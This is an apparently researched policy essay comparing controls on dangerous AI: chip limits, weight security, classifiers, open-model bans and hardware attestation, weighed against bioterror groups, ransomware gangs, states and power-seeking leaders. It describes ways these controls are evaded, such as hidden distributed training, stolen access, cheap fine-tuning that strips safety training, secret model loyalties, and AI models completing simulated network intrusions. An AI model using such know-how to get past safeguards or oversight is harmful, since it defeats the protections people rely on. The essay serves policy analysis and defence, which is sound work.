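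How much this helps depends on the cost of the dangerous task, and Scher and his critic disagree about how much that cost matters. Scher thinks running costs are small compared with the budgets of many bad actors, and cites a paper in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 each. His critic accepts that today's tasks are cheap, but argues that today's models are far from catastrophic and that cost may matter for the hardest tasks models can do. They could both be right at different times. A new ability may at first need so much computation that only rich attackers can afford it, then become cheap as better models need fewer attempts. In that case, chip controls would give defenders some time but would not keep the ability out of reach permanently.

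### Training across many sites

An ordinary training run is hard to hide because its thousands of chips sit together so they can exchange changes to the weights every few seconds. Distributed training reduces this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. For a model of K3's size, sending a full set of changes at half a byte per weight takes about three hours over a 1 gigabit per second connection. The method is practical only if the sites exchange changes rarely, compress them heavily or have better connections.

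Splitting a training run across several clusters does not reduce the total computation it needs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 23 clusters of 750 H100s busy for nearly six months, even if the slow connections between them caused no delay. A criminal group has no such clusters to combine. A state or a large company might, particularly if it had smuggled chips or rented them under different names in several countries. Officials can apply the November rule's limit on linked data centres only if they discover that the centres are linked.

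Barnett describes several ways a government could respond. It could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, making it hard for each site to hold a copy of a very large model. It could also lower the size at which clusters must be monitored, ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic between sites, or leave the search to its intelligence agencies. A capable adversary might disguise the traffic, and a lower size limit would bring universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

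Distributed training and algorithmic progress each make the other a bigger problem for anyone trying to control chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the 23 clusters to three, which would be much easier to hide. Barnett would therefore restrict research on both, and thinks governments would need some of these restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. That would mean controlling ideas as well as hardware, and the American government's attempts to restrict encryption suggest that this could go badly.

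## Which control stops which adversary

A limit on chips hardly affects a terrorist who needs sixteen of them for a day, but it could cripple a government that wants a million AI workers. The effects of the other controls vary just as much between adversaries, and people often disagree about these controls because they are picturing different adversaries. Adversaries also try something else when one obstacle stops them, so how much a control helps depends on how hard their next-best option is.

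### A small group seeking a biological weapon

Suppose five people with no laboratory training want to start an epidemic. They would probably begin with a popular closed model. Its classifier should block them; Anthropic, for example, designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. The developer may also report them. They could then turn to an open model that doesn't refuse requests. No developer would see their questions, and renting enough chips for a thousand answers would cost about $1,300.

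The group could not steal a closed model, but a more capable thief might steal one and publish it, so securing weights protects against the group indirectly. Testing before release would help if it stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model. Rules for large developers would help keep classifiers working, though small and foreign developers may escape both the testing and the rules. Limits on the power of presidents and chief executives make no difference against the group.

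Most of this depends on how much a downloadable model would help. The best evidence comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. A random half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

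The models made no visible difference, but the trial could easily have missed one. There were so few successes that the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

The models seemed to help more with partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills people learn by watching.

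The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It may be a fair guide to the open models available in early 2026, if open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in other fields. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result.

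Participants also had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. A real group would have to, and DNA screening could stop it at that point, whichever model it had used. Amodei fears that a better model would help the group past this obstacle too. Screening and keeping hazardous biology out of open models seem to be the most useful controls against this adversary. Customer checks add protection only while closed models can give help that open ones can't.

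### A criminal gang attacking hospitals

A ransomware gang that targets hospitals has skilled people and perhaps $1 million. It can already break into networks without AI, for example by fooling a help desk, but a model could let it attack many more at once.

AISI tests something close to this on its 32-step simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in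 6 of 10 attempts. It had also become the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But they show that a model can sometimes carry out the whole attack, and a gang with many targets doesn't need it to succeed every time.

The simulated networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, but hospitals are often not well defended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that critical infrastructure may run unpatched software for years, because it can't shut down for an update or because the software's maker has gone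 out of business.

Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted customers, but the gang could steal one customer's access or wait for an open model. In July, GLM-5.2, the most capable open model AISI had tested, stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. If the American developer's report about Zhipu's next model is right, the limited ability of open models offered little protection by September.

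Limits on publication and better security for weights would therefore give hospitals some extra months, but a gang can keep using its old methods in the meantime. Rules for developers could stop it from finding a closed model with weaker safeguards, but not from using an open one. Restraining political leaders would not affect the gang. When GPT-5.5 came so close to Mythos, Axios concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 matters less to a hospital than the first unmonitored model of that kind would, because OpenAI can still watch for misuse.

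Reducing the ransoms that gangs collect would help more than making attacks more expensive. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 networks at $85 each, and 20 victims pay $200,000 each. The $85 is AISI's figure and the other numbers are invented. The gang spends $85,000 and collects $4 million. A tenfold rise in computing costs would cut its profit by $765,000, but better backups that halved the number of victims who pay would cut it by $2 million. A gang that fails at one hospital will try the next, so small hospitals need to be prepared too.

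### A state seeking military superiority

A large state can replace almost anything a control takes away. If a developer closes the state's accounts, it can open more. If it can't buy chips, it can smuggle them, rent them or make worse ones at home. It can use spies to steal closed models, and it can download open ones. Foreign rules on testing and company conduct do not bind its laboratories, and foreigners have little influence over how much power its leaders hold.

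Of these controls, chip limits probably hurt a state most, because military superiority depends on staying ahead of rivals. Better security forces the state to use scarce spies and money for each theft of model weights. Preparation makes its cyberattacks less effective, since repaired software resists any attacker, but does little against new weapons. Together these controls can slow a state down, but a determined one will still end up with powerful AI.

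Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this. They think that trying to secure American AI companies against a superpower's spies would do more harm than good, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send their talent abroad. For rival states they would instead rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would not attempt an AI project that looked likely to give it lasting dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly spoiling the training, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres.

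This kind of deterrence requires each side to know how far the other's AI development has got. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a dangerous model. A state could start a war over a harmless project, or wait so long that its rival has already copied the finished model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce these dangers with inspections and clearly understood warnings. But the effects of sabotage are less certain than those of a nuclear weapon, and nobody knows whether it would delay a major AI project by a week or by a year.

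### A leader seeking unchecked power

A chief executive who wants to seize power already has the weights and the chips, and he decides what his company monitors. Securing the weights restrains him only if sensitive operations also need someone else's approval. Pre-release tests miss any model he keeps for himself, and they may not detect a secret loyalty in a model he sells. If he had published the weights, his opponents would have a model too, but he would still have more chips.

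Outside regulation works best against him. He can't overrule an independent auditor, and a government can cut off his chip supply or, as Anthropic found in June 2026, shut down his service within hours. His next step would be to win the government over, perhaps by becoming a supplier it can't do without.

A head of government is harder to stop because he may appoint the auditors and export officials. He can blacklist a developer that refuses him and buy from another, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on Claude. Courts, legislators, journalists and officials who won't obey illegal orders can still resist him, so he would try to replace or silence them gradually. Preparing society helps against him mainly by keeping those institutions strong.

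Companies and governments can restrain each other only while they remain separate, and a single national AI project would end that separation. Nobody has tested any of this experimentally, so the evidence consists of past coups, a few recent disputes and argument.

### Two proposals that combine controls

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The three propose deterrence against powerful states. Against "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, they propose controls on chips, weights and the use of models, and they assume that each control will sometimes fail.

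Governments would license sales of advanced chips, record each chip's location and inspect the buyers. Developers would secure their weights well enough to defeat rich terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees. They would also filter requests and check customers. Government testing of their safeguards would be compulsory, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm, but it would not require models to be licensed. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

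This suits the first two adversaries fairly well, but the argument about chips is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and its benchmark scores, and infer from this that export controls greatly limit what rogue actors can do. That conclusion would follow only if terrorists trained their own models instead of downloading them.

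Protection would therefore depend mainly on the ban on publishing virology models, which would need China's agreement because the best open models now come from there. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded, because no state gains from terrorists having biological weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on such dangers during the Cold War. Agreement is plausible for biology but less likely for hacking, which states want to do themselves.

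In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models pushes people towards unsupervised providers and leaves poorer countries dependent on foreign companies. He assesses four kinds of control (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) against five threats, including the removal of safeguards, sanctions evasion and large-scale misuse. None of the four deals with every threat, so he proposes using them all, with hardware as the foundation.

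New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, or lose some of their abilities.

Gomes argues convincingly that no single control is enough, but his own evidence suggests that hardware controls are a poor way to stop people removing a model's safeguards. He cites an experiment that weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than 20 cents. A chip could detect such a small job only by inspecting practically everything its owner did. Older chips without the new features would also keep working for years, and sixteen of them can run K3. His rules would be much better at revealing a secret training run or an unauthorised workforce of AI systems.

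Gomes's evidence that restrictions merely displace the danger is mixed. The chip smuggling he cites is relevant. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but office workers ignoring a company policy are weak evidence of how terrorists would behave. If the most capable models could run only on approved machines, their weights would not be open in the usual sense, so his proposal restricts publication more than its title suggests.

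### How far the comparison with nuclear material carries

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Gomes wants an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and accounts for the material in them. He calls the comparison "functional and institutional, not literal", and thinks published weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. The nuclear comparison looks very different for chips and for weights.

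| Question | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, for almost nothing |
| Is it hard to produce? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the first time |
| How much does an attacker need? | An amount set by physics | Less each year for a given ability | One copy |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes, if they know where to look | No, once it is public |

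The comparison is strongest for large training runs. A state needs thousands of scarce chips from a few suppliers, much as a bomb programme needs material that few facilities can make. But an inspector cannot learn what a chip computed last month just by finding it. The signed records that Gomes proposes would help, if nobody could forge them.

Controls on compute become weaker as training requires less of it. A reasonable guess is that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, a bomb that needed 25 kilograms today would need 25 grams in three years, and inspectors would have to rebuild a system designed to detect missing kilograms.

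The comparison with nuclear controls fails almost completely for a terrorist seeking advice. Nuclear controls can still work after a bomb design leaks, because whoever obtains it also needs uranium, whereas someone who obtains good enough model weights can rent the chips to run them the same day. In biology, the closest equivalent to uranium is the DNA and other material that suppliers can refuse to sell, which is another reason to screen orders.

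The political bargain behind nuclear controls would also be hard to copy. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Most countries have much less reason to accept limits on AI unless they get something similar. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chip AI uses. He proposes subsidised computing for poorer countries, and regional bodies to carry out inspections so that the inspected countries also help run the system. The treaty came eleven years after the IAEA was founded, whereas AI developers have recently needed only months to match one another's best models.

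### How one control changes another

Export controls on chips make distillation more attractive, because a developer with little compute gains a lot from any method that needs less of it. They also give a state more reason to steal weights instead of training its own model. Customer checks and security therefore matter more when export controls are tighter. But the controls also help against both distillation and theft, since a company that has distilled or stolen a model still needs chips to serve millions of users.

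Customer checks depend on secure weights, because checking a virologist's identity before she can use a model does little good if a thief has put the unrestricted version online. Customer checks may also make theft more likely, because a state that can no longer buy answers through false accounts has more reason to steal the model. A developer that gets better at closing those accounts should therefore expect more attempts to break in.

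An open model of equal ability undermines both controls, and weaker safeguards at a rival developer undermine them to a lesser extent. A common minimum standard would prevent the weaker safeguards, but it would make open models more attractive to the people it shut out. It therefore works best for abilities that no open model has yet.

Very strong security conflicts with deterrence. Mutual sabotage works only if rivals can see and reach each other's projects, and SL5 would prevent both. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sealing off a project would alarm rivals and increase the danger of attack, but Thiergart argues that a developer expecting sabotage needs more security. Inspections could partly reconcile security with deterrence, because a government could guard its weights closely and still let a rival confirm what it was training.

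Controls built for terrorists and foreign states can also help a country's own leader abuse power, especially the power to disable chips remotely. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, keep a tamper-evident log of each shutdown for independent auditors, and make the powers expire unless legislators renewed them. These protections would slow an emergency shutdown, which matters more against a hacking campaign that lasts hours than against a training run that lasts months.

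Preparation depends on the time that the other controls provide, and it reduces the harm when they fail. Once hospitals have fixed the security flaws that a closed model can find, the theft of that model or the release of an equally capable one does them much less harm.
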